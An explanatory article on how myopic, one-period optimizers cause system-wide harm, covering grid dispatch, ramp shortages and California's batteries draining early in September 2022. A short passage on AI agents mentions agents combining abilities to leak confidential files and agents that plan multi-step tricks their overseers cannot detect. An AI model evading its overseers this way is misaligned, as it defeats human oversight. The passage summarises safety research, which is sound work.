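# How automated systems that optimize one period at a time can cause system-wide harm

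## What it means for an automated optimizer to be short-sighted

An automated optimizer is a program that repeatedly picks the available action that scores best on some measure, such as profit, cost or a reward signal. Such programs schedule power plants and trade shares. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, often learn their behavior in a similar way. An optimizer is short-sighted, or myopic, if it counts only the effects an action has immediately or within the next few minutes. Many short-sighted optimizers do useful work without causing trouble.

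For example, a program that runs a large battery on a power grid might sell all the stored energy at four on a hot afternoon because the price of electricity is good. By seven the sun is low, people are home with the air conditioning on, and the price has more than tripled, but the battery is empty. The program made no error by its own measure, because selling was the most profitable choice at four and it attached no value to having a full battery later. California's batteries began to discharge too early for much the same reason on 6 September 2022, as Alderete reports in *Performance of Batteries in CAISO during the 2022 Heat Wave* (CAISO is the state's main grid operator). An owner who sells too early loses some money, but when hundreds do so on the same afternoon, the grid can run short of power in the evening, which harms other people too.

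### Two decision rules

| Myopic rule | Far-sighted rule |
|---|---|
| Choose the action *a* that maximizes r(s, a) | Choose the action *a* that maximizes r(s, a) + γV(s′) |

The state s is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. For the battery, this is the energy it holds, the hour and the current price. The action a is what the system does, here selling or holding, and the reward r(s, a) is what that action earns immediately.

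The far-sighted rule adds a second term. Here s′ ("s prime") is the carried-over state, meaning what this period's decision leaves for the next, such as the energy left in a battery, the output level of a generator that can only speed up slowly, the shares a trader still holds, or the fish left in a lake. The continuation value, V(s′), is what that state is worth over all later periods. When outcomes are uncertain, V is an average over the possibilities. The discount rate γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, $100 counts as $90 if it arrives one period from now and $81 if it arrives in two.

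When γ is 0, the second term vanishes and the far-sighted rule becomes the myopic one. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards), uses "myopic" for this case.

One finds V by working backward from the last period, where the value of a state is just the best reward available in it, since nothing follows. In each earlier period, the value is the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. This calculation is manageable for one battery over one day, but it soon becomes too big to do exactly for a large system with many linked parts, so engineers use an estimate.

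### When myopia is free and when it is expensive

Suppose a wind farm without storage can produce 1 megawatt-hour (MWh) in the afternoon, when the price is $60 per MWh, and another in the evening, when the price is $200, and that γ is 1. The farm earns $60 in the afternoon if it sells and nothing if it stops its turbines, but it can earn $200 in the evening either way. Because the continuation value is the same for both options, it doesn't affect the choice, and both rules lead the farm to sell. The farm earns $260 in total, and foresight could not increase that amount.

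If the wind farm is replaced with a battery that holds 1 MWh and cannot recharge before night, the two rules lead to different choices. Under the myopic rule, selling is worth $60 and holding is worth $0, so the battery sells. Under the far-sighted rule, selling is worth $60 + V(empty), which is $60, and holding is worth $0 + V(full), which is $200, so the battery holds. Myopia therefore costs the owner $140, or 70% of what the battery could have earned. Any γ above 0.3 is enough to avoid this loss, since 0.3 × $200 is $60. The loss to everyone else can be larger. If the evening turns out short of power, some customers lose power because the battery is empty, and Philpott, Ferris and Mays (2025), in *Electricity Dispatch and Pricing using Agent Decision Rules*, put the cost of that at $1,000 per MWh in their main worked example.

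Power-market economists make the same distinction. In *Electricity Market Design*, Hogan (2021) explains that a grid operator can solve one period at a time and still get efficient prices if the periods are independent, but has to look ahead if physical limits link them.

Short-sighted decisions can do harm that lasts beyond a single period. One example in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. When its battery is low, it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. Recharging takes one period and earns nothing, while waiting earns a little, so a short-sighted rule never picks recharging. The robot either waits indefinitely on a low battery or searches until the battery dies and someone has to rescue it, with a penalty worth three cans.

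A system that decides one period at a time is not myopic if it uses a good continuation value, V. Philpott and colleagues modeled one day on a small grid with a single generator and a single battery. When demand was predictable, the cheapest plan for all 24 hours together cost $48,470, and 24 separate one-hour decisions reproduced that plan exactly when each included the right V. The trouble with a myopic one-period decision is therefore the missing V. A V that ignores uncertainty can also raise costs. When demand was random, decisions that used a V meant for a predictable day cost $54,255 on average, against $52,406 with a V that allowed for the randomness.

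Real power markets often leave out V, the value of the state left behind. A battery or power plant submits an offer listing quantities and the price it wants for each, and Philpott and colleagues point out that the usual format has no place for V. Leaving it out may have been reasonable when limits that link one period to the next mattered less. It works less well for batteries, because stored energy typically becomes more valuable as the battery empties, and an offer fixed for a whole hour cannot reflect that rise.

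V is also a forecast, so two careful optimizers can disagree about it. In another of the paper's examples, two batteries each hold 1 MWh while the price is $2, and the next price will be either $1 or $3. The owner of battery A thinks the low price has a 60% chance. That makes a stored MWh worth 0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $3 = $1.80, so A sells. The owner of battery B reverses the odds, values the stored MWh at $2.20, and holds. Two myopic batteries would both have sold. If the two prices are equally likely, the paper's cost figures imply an average generating cost over both periods of $6.00 when both sell immediately and $5.25 when B holds.

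### Three things that people call short-sightedness

The myopic rule gives later periods no weight, so a program that follows it would sell at four o'clock even if it had a perfect forecast of the evening price.

Other programs give later periods their full weight, but only within a limited stretch of future time called the look-ahead window. They assign no value to whatever remains at the end of it. At four o'clock, a battery program with a one-hour window considers prices only until five, finds none better than the current price, and sells. By six, when the seven o'clock price enters the window, the battery has no energy left to hold back. CAISO's Market Surveillance Committee has said that the window in the operator's real-time market is too short to work out what stored energy is worth, and that batteries can discharge before the energy is most useful. A longer window helps, as does adding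 a continuation value, which estimates the later worth of whatever remains at the end of the window.

People also call an agent short-sighted when it ignores what its actions do to others. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* reserves the term "time-limited myopia" for a discount rate of zero, yet in a footnote it treats betrayal in the prisoner's dilemma as a more myopic act than cooperation. (In that game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both do it.) Ignoring the future and ignoring others are easy to confuse, but an agent can do either without the other. Suppose a fish left in a lake today will be worth $10 next year. An owner with the only boat on the lake should count the full $10. With ten boats, each equally likely to catch that fish, an owner can expect only $1 from leaving it, and will take it now for anything more than that, however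 patient the owner is. The lake still empties even though each owner counts the continuation value, because nine-tenths of that value goes to other people.

A myopic optimizer picks whatever scores best now or within a short window and gives no weight to what follows. Ignoring effects on others is a separate fault, which lengthening the window does not fix.

### Safe alone, harmful together

A component is locally safe if it stays within its own limits and does no unacceptable harm when judged alone, one decision at a time. System-level harm is damage that many components cause together and that nobody could find by inspecting any single one.

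Suppose that a grid has 3,000 batteries of 1 MWh each and will need 2,000 MWh from them in the evening. A tester lets one battery's program sell its energy in the afternoon. The other 2,999 batteries are still full, so there is no shortage in the evening and the battery passes. The tester can repeat this for every battery, and all of them will pass. But when the batteries go into service together, they all respond to the same afternoon price by selling, and the grid enters the evening 2,000 MWh short. Testing each battery more carefully would not have helped, because every test relied on the other batteries being full, which was no longer true once they all sold. Checking one decision at a time can miss the problem in a similar way, because a sale in the afternoon does no harm until the evening.

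Researchers on AI agents have reached the same conclusion more abstractly. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, count an agent as unsafe if it ever asks a computer to run a program from some dangerous set, and they show that agents that are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives nearly the simplest possible example, in which one agent has ability X, another has ability Y, and the two together can reach a forbidden outcome that requires both. For instance, one agent might be able to read confidential files and the other to send messages outside the company.

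These proofs show that such a thing can happen, but not how often it does. Spera reports that of 900 records of AI systems using several tools, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed two or more abilities at once. That makes the structure common, but the figure does not measure how many of those combinations were dangerous. The batteries do not fit Spera's pattern, because no battery supplies an ability that another lacks. The harm comes from many batteries taking the same ordinary action on the same afternoon.

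Better components may not help much either. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that when language models deliberate in sequence, an early judgment can spread to later models whether or not it is correct, and that this persists across model families and sizes. Official guidance has begun to address this kind of problem. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, advise organizations that deploy several agents together to test for behavior that emerges from the agents' interaction, even if each agent has passed its own safety evaluation.

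Some AI safety researchers nevertheless want agents to be myopic. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue in *MONA* (2025) that an agent that learns only from immediate reward has no incentive to set up a trick that is rewarded only several steps later, even one that its human overseers could not detect. On that view, leaving out the continuation value is a safeguard, even though it makes the agent empty the battery too soon, and an engineer who adds the value back to protect the grid also gives the agent a reason to plan around its overseers.

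## Ramping shortages when power plants are scheduled one interval at a time

Engineers call a change in a power plant's output over time a ramp, and every plant has a limit on how fast it can ramp. A plant's current output therefore limits what it can produce five minutes from now, so its output level is a carried-over state, like the energy in a battery.

Supply on a power grid has to match demand continuously. Grid operators achieve this mainly through dispatch, in which a computer calculates about every five minutes how much each running plant should produce. Wind and solar farms mostly produce what the weather allows, so the other plants have to cover net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. On a sunny day, net load climbs steeply in the late afternoon as the sun goes down and people come home. In the fall of 2025, it climbed by an average of almost 12,000 megawatts (MW)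 between 3 and 7 p.m. in the territory of MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States. The average climb a year earlier was 7,000 MW, according to *IMM Quarterly Report* (2026) by Milton of Potomac Economics, MISO's independent market monitor.

In its simplest form, dispatch solves this problem for a single interval t:

minimize Σᵢ cᵢ gᵢ(t) + p u(t)

Here gᵢ(t) is the output of plant i, cᵢ is that plant's cost per MWh, u(t) is the demand that goes unserved, and p is a large penalty on unserved demand. Total output plus unserved demand must equal net load, d(t). No plant may exceed its capacity or change its output from the previous interval, gᵢ(t − 1), by more than its ramp limit Rᵢ. The rule is myopic because it includes the previous interval but not the next one.

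### Two plants and one steep rise

*Comparative Assessment of Look-Ahead Economic Dispatch and Ramp Products for Grid Flexibility* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests dispatch methods on a grid with two plants, each with a capacity of 500 MW. G1 costs $25 per MWh and can cross its whole output range in five minutes. G2 costs $30 per MWh and can change its output by only 50 MW in that time. Suppose demand is 420 MW in one interval and 590 MW in the next, and G2 starts at zero.

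| | One interval at a time | With G2 started early |
|---|---|---|
| First interval (420 MW) | G1 420, G2 0 | G1 380, G2 40 |
| Second interval (590 MW) | G1 500, G2 50 | G1 500, G2 90 |
| Shortage in second interval | 40 MW | none |

One-interval dispatch meets the first 420 MW with G1 alone, because G1 is cheaper. Five minutes later, G1 can add its last 80 MW and G2 can add 50 MW, for a total of 550 MW, which is 40 MW too little. This shortage occurs even though both plants stay within their limits and follow every instruction. They have 1,000 MW of capacity between them, but G2 can't increase its output fast enough.

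Running G2 at 40 MW in the first interval prevents the shortage. Over five minutes, G2 produces 3.33 MWh, and each MWh costs $5 more than it would from G1, so the precaution costs about $17. Zhang and colleagues price a shortage at $2,500 per MWh to reflect the cost of emergency measures such as starting fast plants at short notice. At that price, the shortage costs about $8,300. Avoiding it also requires about $100 of extra generation from G2 in the second interval. With that included, the precaution is worth taking if the chance of the steep rise is more than about 1 in 500.

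### A reserve shortage on a September evening

MISO dispatches power plants one interval at a time. On 25 September 2025, it ran short of operating reserve for 40 minutes. Operating reserve is the spare generating capacity that operators hold to replace a failed plant or cover a forecast error. Prices during the shortage averaged $3,150 per MWh, about 80 times the average for that fall. Milton reports that reserve shortages doubled from the previous fall, mainly between 5 and 7 p.m., and attributes the increase to a steeper evening rise in net load.

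Potomac Economics then reran MISO's software with a higher floor on one of its reserve requirements. In the rerun, the program that recommends which plants to switch on called for more than 1,200 MW of additional capacity, and the shortage became about half as long and half as severe. This remedy acts before dispatch, since a plant that is off cannot ramp until it has started. The event is therefore better evidence of the harm a steep evening ramp can cause than of the harm from one-interval dispatch.

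### Look-ahead dispatch and ramp products

One remedy is look-ahead dispatch, which adds up costs over the current interval and the next W intervals:

minimize the sum, over k = 0, 1, …, W, of [Σᵢ cᵢ gᵢ(t + k) + p u(t + k)]

The capacity limits apply in every interval, and the ramp limits apply between consecutive intervals. The operator carries out only the first interval of the plan. Five minutes later it moves the window forward, updates the forecast and solves the problem again. This procedure is called rolling-window dispatch. In the two-plant example, the window only needs to include the second interval. The total cost then includes both the $17 and the $8,300, so the cheapest plan starts G2 early.

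The other remedy keeps the one-interval calculation and adds ramp products, which pay plants to hold ramping room. Let hᵢ be the extra output that plant i promises to be able to deliver W intervals from now. Leaving aside any demand that the operator already expects to go unserved, the added conditions are:

- hᵢ ≤ W Rᵢ, so a plant cannot promise more than it can ramp in that time
- gᵢ(t) + hᵢ ≤ the capacity of plant i, so it cannot promise capacity that it is already using
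- Σᵢ hᵢ ≥ d(t + W) − d(t), so the promises together cover the forecast rise in net load

Similar conditions cover downward ramps, and operators can add a margin for forecast error.

With a five-minute ramp product, the two plants together must hold 170 MW of ramping room. When G1 produces 420 MW, it has 80 MW of room and G2 has 50 MW, which is 40 MW too little. Moving 40 MW of output from G1 to G2 raises G1's room to 120 MW and meets the requirement exactly, so the ramp product leads to the same schedule as look-ahead dispatch. Each further megawatt of room would require moving another megawatt of output to a plant that costs $5 per MWh more, so the price of ramping room is $5 per MWh. That price serves as a continuation value because it puts a value on the ramping room the current decision leaves for the next interval.

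A ramp product protects the grid only over the duration it covers. Suppose the operator buys a ten-minute product instead, and demand rises to 590 MW and stays there. Over ten minutes, G1 can add 80 MW and G2 100 MW, together more than the required 170 MW. The product therefore changes nothing in the first interval, and the grid is still 40 MW short five minutes later. Zhang and colleagues find the same kind of failure in two simulations. In one, adding a five-minute product gives the same dispatch as looking ahead.

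American operators use different mixes of the two remedies. As of 2026, MISO combines one-interval dispatch with ramp products, while CAISO, the California operator, looks ahead several intervals and also buys a ramp product (Chen, Norambuena and Tong, *Ramping Procurement and Bid-Cost Recovery in Real-Time Market*, 2026). MISO's products cover 10 and 30 minutes, and CAISO and New York's operator both look ahead about an hour (Zhao, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, *On the Viability of Stochastic Economic Dispatch for Real-Time Energy Market Clearing*, 2023). Around 2020, PJM, which serves much of the mid-Atlantic region, looked ahead about 15 minutes, and ERCOT, the Texas operator, had considered look-ahead dispatch but had not adopted it (Biggar and Hesamzadeh, *Do We Need to Implement Multi-Interval Real-Time Markets?*, 2022, appendix).

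### Why the two remedies drift apart

Zhang and colleagues give a proof that ramp products can allow the same schedules as look-ahead dispatch at a single step, if the plants start from the same output levels. The operator needs a product for every duration up to the end of the window, and two rules. First, the room a plant promises may not shrink from one duration to the next, or grow by more than the plant can ramp in one interval. Second, the total room added from one duration to the next must cover the added net load. Without the second rule, an operator could hold enough room for a 10 MW rise over five minutes and an 80 MW rise over ten, and still be unable to deliver the 70 MW needed in the second five minutes.

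The proof seems to overlook plans in which a plant's output dips and then recovers. For example, a plant already at its maximum of 10 MW can follow demand that falls from 10 MW to zero and then returns to 10 MW. The second rule would still require the plant to promise 10 MW of room to increase output, which it does not have.

Even if look-ahead dispatch and dispatch with ramp products have the same options in one interval, they may not in the next. Look-ahead dispatch minimizes generating costs over the whole window, while dispatch with ramp products counts only the current interval's generating cost and treats the later ramp as a requirement to meet. Two operators using different methods could therefore choose differently from identical options. Their plants would then start the next interval at different output levels, so the operators' options would differ from then on.

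Zhang and colleagues simulated a day on a grid of ten generators. Together, the generators have a capacity of 2,561 MW and can raise output by about 120 MW every five minutes. The demand curve is a projection for MISO's region in August 2032, scaled to five levels. The table gives the unserved energy in MWh.

| Peak demand (MW) | Look-ahead, 10 min | Ramp product, 10 min | Look-ahead, 60 min | Ramp product, 60 min | Ramp products, 10, 30 and 60 min |
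|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,194 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,286 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2,332 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| 2,377 | 18.9 | 18.2 | 11.5 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 2,561 | 201.1 | 214.6 | 165.1 | 180.5 | 177.1 |

At the highest load, where peak demand equals the capacity of the whole fleet, look-ahead dispatch reduced the shortage by 12 to 15 MWh compared with ramp products over the same horizon. Extending the look-ahead window from 10 to 60 minutes reduced it by 36 MWh, so the length of the window mattered more than the choice of remedy. All these reductions are small compared with the day's demand of about 33,500 MWh.

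At the three middle loads, the ten-minute ramp product did slightly better than ten-minute look-ahead dispatch. Neither method optimizes the whole day, so neither is guaranteed to do better at every load. A longer product did not always help. With a peak of 2,332 MW, the 60-minute product left more demand unserved than the 10-minute product. The two extra rules made no difference at any load when Zhang and colleagues combined them with 5- and 10-minute products.

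The simulation assumes perfect forecasts, which favors look-ahead dispatch. Its plants ramp more slowly than those on real grids, and it leaves out batteries, whose stored energy also links one period to the next.

### A rule that needs no forecast

*Duration-Aware Ramp Adequacy Screening* (Zhang, Looney and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with some of the same authors, describes a rule that prevents ramp shortages without looking ahead. The rule divides each plant's spare capacity by its ramp limit to find how long the plant could keep increasing output at its maximum rate. In the two-plant example, G1 at 420 MW could do so for another 48 seconds, and G2 at zero could do so for 50 minutes. The rule first increases output from the plants with the most time left when demand rises, and first reduces output from those with the least time left when demand falls.

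The rule uses only current information, but the paper proves that it leaves no more demand unserved than a plan made with perfect knowledge of the future, as long as transmission lines impose no limits. The rule does this by spreading the remaining room across the plants, which protects the carried-over state. A shortage like the one in the two-plant example therefore comes from ignoring that state rather than from lacking a forecast.

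This protection can be expensive because the rule ignores fuel costs. It would use G2 ahead of G1 even on a day with no steep rise. Zhang, Looney and colleagues therefore propose it for emergencies, in a version that also accounts for generating costs and stays within transmission line limits. They tested that version on a synthetic model of the Texas grid. Using it from 4 to 8 p.m. cut unserved energy from 2,275 to 723 MWh and raised production costs by about 3%. Waiting until 6 p.m. to switch it on left 1,929 MWh unserved, because by then many plants had little or no room left to increase output.

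The best combination of ramp products in that test cut unserved energy by 28%, but a 120-minute product used alone increased it by 5%. The researchers had reduced every plant's ramp limit to 4% of its original value, so these figures are not a prediction for Texas.

### What forecast errors do to look-ahead dispatch

Scheduling over a longer window relies on more of the forecast, including its errors. Using data from California and Texas, Chen and colleagues find that look-ahead dispatch, which optimizes over several intervals, beats one-interval dispatch when forecasts are accurate and ramping needs are tight. The advantage shrinks when forecast errors are large and ramping needs are moderate. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which look-ahead dispatch could do worse than one-interval dispatch if the errors in its input data were too large.

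Grid operators can reduce ramping shortages by planning for many possible futures instead of a single forecast. Zhao and colleagues simulated such a method on a real, full-sized transmission grid and found that it saved over 50% more than ramp products did. They could also solve each problem within the five minutes that dispatch allows. Solving the problems fast enough had been a main obstacle to using the method. At the time of their paper, no American operator used it.

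### Could the owners of the plants supply the foresight?

Biggar and Hesamzadeh argue that the dispatch calculation may not need to look ahead. Each plant's owner knows its ramp limit. An owner who expects a high price in ten minutes has a reason to start raising output now, and can do so by offering power below cost. The dispatch program then chooses the right output without a forecast, because the offers already include the value of being ready for later intervals.

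In one example, demand drops from 100 to 50 MW, and a plant can change its output by only 5 MW per interval. If the owner waited for the drop before reducing output, the plant would produce too much power at a loss. The owner expects the price to rise to $94 per MWh just before the drop and then fall to $49. The owner's most profitable offers lower the plant's output from 60 MW to about 46 MW before the drop, even though the power it gives up would have been profitable at the time. With these offers, one-interval dispatch produces the same schedule as look-ahead dispatch.

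Biggar and Hesamzadeh prove that this works in general if the owners' price forecasts are right on average and four conditions hold:

- No participant is large enough to influence the price.
- Supply curves slope upward or demand curves slope downward, without jumps.
- Participants may submit any offers they like.
- The network itself has no limits that link one interval to the next.

They add that owners can prepare for several possible futures, whereas standard look-ahead dispatch plans for only one.

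The two-plant example falls far short of the first condition. Suppose G2's owner runs the plant at 40 MW in the first interval and the price in the second is $35 per MWh, just enough to make up for the early loss on each megawatt. The owner earns about $21 over the two intervals. If the owner runs G2 at 39 MW instead, the grid ends up 1 MW short, the price rises to $2,500 per MWh, and the owner earns about $18,300. Real grids have many more plants, but only those with ramping room left can help in a ramp shortage, so an owner is especially likely to influence the price when foresight matters most. Guo, Chen and Tong (2019) use the same assumption in part of their analysis in *Pricing Multi-Interval Dispatch under Uncertainty*, but note that it rarely holds strictly in practice.

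The example also shows why the second condition matters. If G2 runs at 40 MW in the first interval, the plants can deliver exactly 590 MW in the second. Serving one megawatt less would save $30 per MWh and serving one more would cost $2,500, so any price between the two is consistent with the schedule. An owner who expects $30 has no reason to start G2 early, and the shortage returns. Biggar and Hesamzadeh reply that real demand falls more gradually as prices rise, because customers would cut back at different prices, but they acknowledge that many power systems have modeled demand as fixed.

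Market rules can conflict with the third condition. Some markets require offers to reflect costs, to stop owners from abusing market power. But in the example with falling demand, the plant's most profitable offer at one point starts at about −$85 per MWh, while its true marginal cost starts at $50. Biggar and Hesamzadeh accept that such rules might have to change. MISO's monitor also examines plants that run when prices do not appear to justify it. Milton reports in the spring *IMM Quarterly Report* (2025) that the monitor investigated five units that season for possible uneconomic production and recommended a sanction against one. A plant that runs at a loss to prepare for a ramp could attract the same suspicion.

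If Biggar and Hesamzadeh are right, owners in Australia's one-interval market should already be submitting offers that depart from their costs before steep ramps. They present this as a testable prediction, not a finding.

### Whether prices reward preparation

Look-ahead dispatch also depends on plant owners following its instructions. In the two-plant example, the first-interval price under look-ahead dispatch is $25 per MWh, because G1 would supply any extra demand. At that price, G2 loses $5 per MWh. It recovers the money in the second interval, when the price is $35, but only if demand rises as forecast. Chen and colleagues show that an operator could prevent such losses by paying all plants a single, higher price, but consumers would then pay more. Guo and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no single price, however high, can make following a rolling-window schedule the most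 profitable choice for every plant. Operators make separate payments to the plants that lose out, but these payments can give owners a reason to distort their offers.

*Lost Opportunity Costs Under Ramp Stress* (Looney, Zhang and Xie, 2026) measures how much more each plant could have earned by choosing its own output at the market's prices. With perfect forecasts, the total on the ten-generator grid with severe ramp limits was $8,433 with a ramp product and $2,483 with look-ahead dispatch. Two generators bore 90% of the $8,433. On a 93-generator grid, look-ahead dispatch still left plants with smaller losses in most cases when forecast errors were about 1%, but with larger losses in most cases at 3%. Looney, Zhang and Xie caution that the reversal may be specific to their setup, in which look-ahead dispatch relied on a much longer forecast than the ramp product did.

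Owners who foresee a shortage also need the market to pay the shortage price. On 10 March 2025, MISO's dispatch ran out of energy that could ramp fast enough, as solar output fell and wind output came in below forecast. MISO's staff can adjust the demand figure that the dispatch program uses, to account for things the model leaves out. According to Milton, an adjustment that reflected actual conditions would have produced a price of $3,500 per MWh for 20 minutes. MISO chose smaller adjustments, which lowered prices by roughly $3,000 per MWh and had a market impact of $71 million. MISO later agreed that its choices had not been ideal.

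An owner who had predicted the shortage perfectly would therefore have received about $500 per MWh instead of $3,500. That would still cover a loss of $5 per MWh many times over, but it might not cover the total losses of an owner who has to prepare on many evenings for each shortage that occurs.

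## California's batteries run down before the peak, 6 September 2022

A power plant at the wrong output level can often correct it within an hour, but a battery that has sold its energy may have to wait until the next day for power cheap enough to recharge. Its state of charge, the energy it holds at a given moment, is therefore a carried-over state that dispatch has to protect for many hours. On 6 September 2022, the most critical day of a ten-day heat wave, the batteries on California's grid ran down too early, and CAISO, the grid operator, came close to cutting off customers that evening.

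### The afternoon and evening

CAISO's markets then included 60 batteries that could produce more than 4,000 MW and store about 15,000 MWh, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. Fully charged, they could run at full output for almost four hours. The *Special Report on Battery Storage* (2023), by CAISO's in-house Department of Market Monitoring, shows that the batteries usually started to discharge at around 6 p.m. before the heat wave.

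On 6 September the batteries started discharging much earlier. CAISO's Market Surveillance Committee, a panel of three outside experts, later reconstructed the day from public data (Bushnell, Harvey and Hobbs (2024), in *Opinion on Order 831 Rules for Bidding above the Soft Offer Cap*). Battery output was low at 1:15 p.m., began to rise at 1:30 and was at least 1,500 MW between 3 and 4. CAISO's staff began ordering batteries to cut their output at about 3:30, and by 5 it was close to zero. At around 6 p.m. the batteries held 2,000 to 3,000 MWh less than at the same time on the days before and after.

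Demand reached a record 52,061 MW that day, almost 1,800 MW above the previous record, set in 2006. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *California consumers respond to appeals for electricity conservation during heat wave* (2022) puts the peak at 4:55 p.m., at a slightly lower 51,426 MW. At 5:17 p.m. CAISO declared its highest emergency level, which allowed it to order rotating outages, short blackouts that move from one area to another (CAISO's *Rotating power outages are now possible to protect grid* (2022)). The hardest hours were still ahead, because solar output was about to disappear. During the heat wave, net load was highest on average between 7 and 8 p.m., according to the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *Quarterly Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2022).

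That evening CAISO could not meet its operating reserve requirement with the resources it had, so it armed up to 800 MW of customer load, meaning it prepared to disconnect those customers at short notice. Armed load counts toward the reserve, which freed some reserve plants to serve demand. Arming load is the last step before rotating outages.

Bushnell and colleagues attribute the reserve shortfall to the early discharge. The missing 2,000 to 3,000 MWh, spread over the three hours from 6 to 9 p.m., comes to between 700 and 1,000 MW, which roughly matches the shortfall.

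No rotating outages followed. At 5:48 p.m. the state's emergency office sent a text message asking people in the hotter, more populated counties to turn off whatever they could until 9 p.m. Bloomberg's *A Text Alert May Have Saved California From Power Blackouts* reports that demand fell by 1,200 MW between 5:50 and 5:55. Elliot Mainzer, CAISO's chief executive, put the drop at about 2,000 MW over 20 to 30 minutes in the Los Angeles Times' *A text asked millions of Californians to save energy* (2022). The U.S. Energy Information Administration reports that within five minutes demand was more than 2,100 MW below the forecast made an hour earlier, but that gap also includes any error in the forecast.

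Imports were larger than any of these figures. About 6,500 MW of net imports reached the grid when it was under the most strain, and another 1,000 MW came through a real-time market that covers much of the western United States (CAISO's *California ISO posts analysis of September heat wave* (2022)).

Batteries also helped, supplying nearly 2,700 MW between 6 and 7 p.m., slightly more than two-thirds of their capacity, according to Bloomberg's *California’s Battery Problems Heighten Threat of Power Outages*. That was more than any estimate of what the text message saved, so the evening would have been much worse without them. Even so, the escape was narrow, and wholesale power cost $375 million that day, against a daily average of about $110 million for the month, according to an earlier presentation by Alderete, *September Heatwave Analysis* (2022).

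### A window that ended before the peak

CAISO schedules power in stages. The day-ahead market plans all 24 hours together, so it saves stored energy for the evening if its forecast is right. A fifteen-minute market then plans up to two hours ahead, and the five-minute dispatch program sets what each battery does. Alderete says this program looks 50 minutes ahead, while the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring says 65. Under either figure, a calculation made at 1:30 p.m. extended no later than 2:35, hours before the evening.

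Within the window, the program tracks each battery's state of charge, s, with a simple equation:

s(t + 1) = s(t) + η c(t) − d(t)

Here c(t) is the energy the battery buys in interval t, d(t) is the energy it sells, and η (eta) is the fraction of the purchased energy that survives storage. The equation stops the program from selling the same energy twice, but it puts no value on the energy left at the end of the window. The only stand-in for that value is the owner's offer, b, the lowest price at which the owner is willing to sell. For a battery with 1 MWh left, the rule is roughly this:

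sell now if p(t) ≥ b and no later price in the window is higher than p(t)

Suppose a battery's owner offers to sell at $300 per MWh. The price is $500 at 2 p.m., will not rise before 3 p.m., and will reach $1,500 at the evening peak. The program sells the MWh at 2 p.m. because $500 is above the offer and no price in the window is higher. The owner earns $500 instead of $1,500. The grid saves $500 in the afternoon because another plant can produce 1 MWh less, but it then needs a replacement MWh in the evening, which costs $1,500. The sale therefore costs the owner and the grid $1,000 each, measured separately.

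Alderete finds this pattern in the actual dispatch on 6 September.

The $1,500 in the example depends on what the other batteries do. If most of the fleet holds its energy, the evening is better supplied and the price may not get that high, but if most of the fleet sells at 2 p.m., a battery that is still full at 7 p.m. is worth even more. Setting the right continuation value for one battery therefore involves forecasting how the rest of the fleet will behave.

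### Why the owners did not correct it

An owner can make up for a short window by raising b. Owners also had a strong reason to keep their batteries full. Many had already sold evening energy in the day-ahead market, and an owner has to buy back any sold energy the battery cannot deliver at the real-time price.

One obstacle was a cap of $1,000 per MWh on battery offers. CAISO had raised the limit on some other offers, such as imports, to $2,000 during the heat wave, but the rules required proof of cost for offers above $1,000, and CAISO had no working procedure for batteries to supply it. The rules dated from 2016, when the concern was gas plants with high fuel bills. A gas plant can prove its fuel cost with an invoice, but the main cost of selling from a battery is the money it could have earned by selling later.

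The cap matters only when prices are very high. In the example, an owner who offers at $1,000 keeps the battery full at 2 p.m., since the price is only $500. If the afternoon price rises to $1,100, the program sells the energy even though the owner knows it will be worth $1,500 later, and the owner loses $400. Cody Hill of Rev Renewables, which owns batteries, told Bloomberg that this is what happened, and that owners had no way to signal that they wanted to wait once prices were above the cap. The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring considers the cap a partial explanation.

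Bushnell and colleagues think the cap played a smaller part. Battery output had reached 1,000 MW before prices reached $1,000, so the cap cannot explain how the discharge started. Most owners had offered power at prices far below the cap. A higher cap would have affected perhaps a few hundred megawatts that afternoon.

They put more weight on the delay before a new offer took effect. Owners had to submit offers at least 75 minutes before the hour they applied to. An owner who noticed the surge at once could submit a new offer by 1:45 p.m. for the hour starting at 3. An owner who missed that deadline had until 2:45 to change the offer for the hour starting at 4. A four-hour battery running at full output from 1:30 to 4 p.m. would have used more than 60% of its charge. So nobody could save the energy during the first part of the afternoon, because the dispatch program did not account for the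 evening and the owners, who could, were unable to change their offers in time.

The delay also helps explain why the offers were low to begin with. A battery earns some of its income by responding to small, unexpected changes in demand, and an owner who offers at $1,000 all day as a precaution gives up that income. Offering at a lower price, however, risks using up the whole charge in a surge that nobody predicted. According to Bushnell and colleagues, owners had no way to forecast the surge on 6 September.

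### Transmission limits, regulation and other drains

The surge began at about the time power from neighboring states became harder to import. From 1:30 to around 3:20 p.m., transmission limits restricted imports from the desert Southwest, where prices stayed low until about 3. In the five-minute schedule, transfers to CAISO through the western real-time market fell from 2,672 MW at 12:10 p.m. to 912 MW at 2:50. The fifteen-minute schedule for 2:50 had 3,323 MW coming in, about 2,400 MW more. Bushnell and colleagues think this gap probably contributed to the discharge, since something had to replace the power that did not arrive.

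Batteries are good at regulation, which means adjusting output every few seconds to correct small mismatches between supply and demand. Alderete shows that providing regulation drained batteries faster than the dispatch program projected. During the heat wave, batteries provided all of CAISO's regulation in some intervals. Their schedules for upward regulation, which uses up charge, were about twice the 2022 average from 5 p.m. to 9 p.m.

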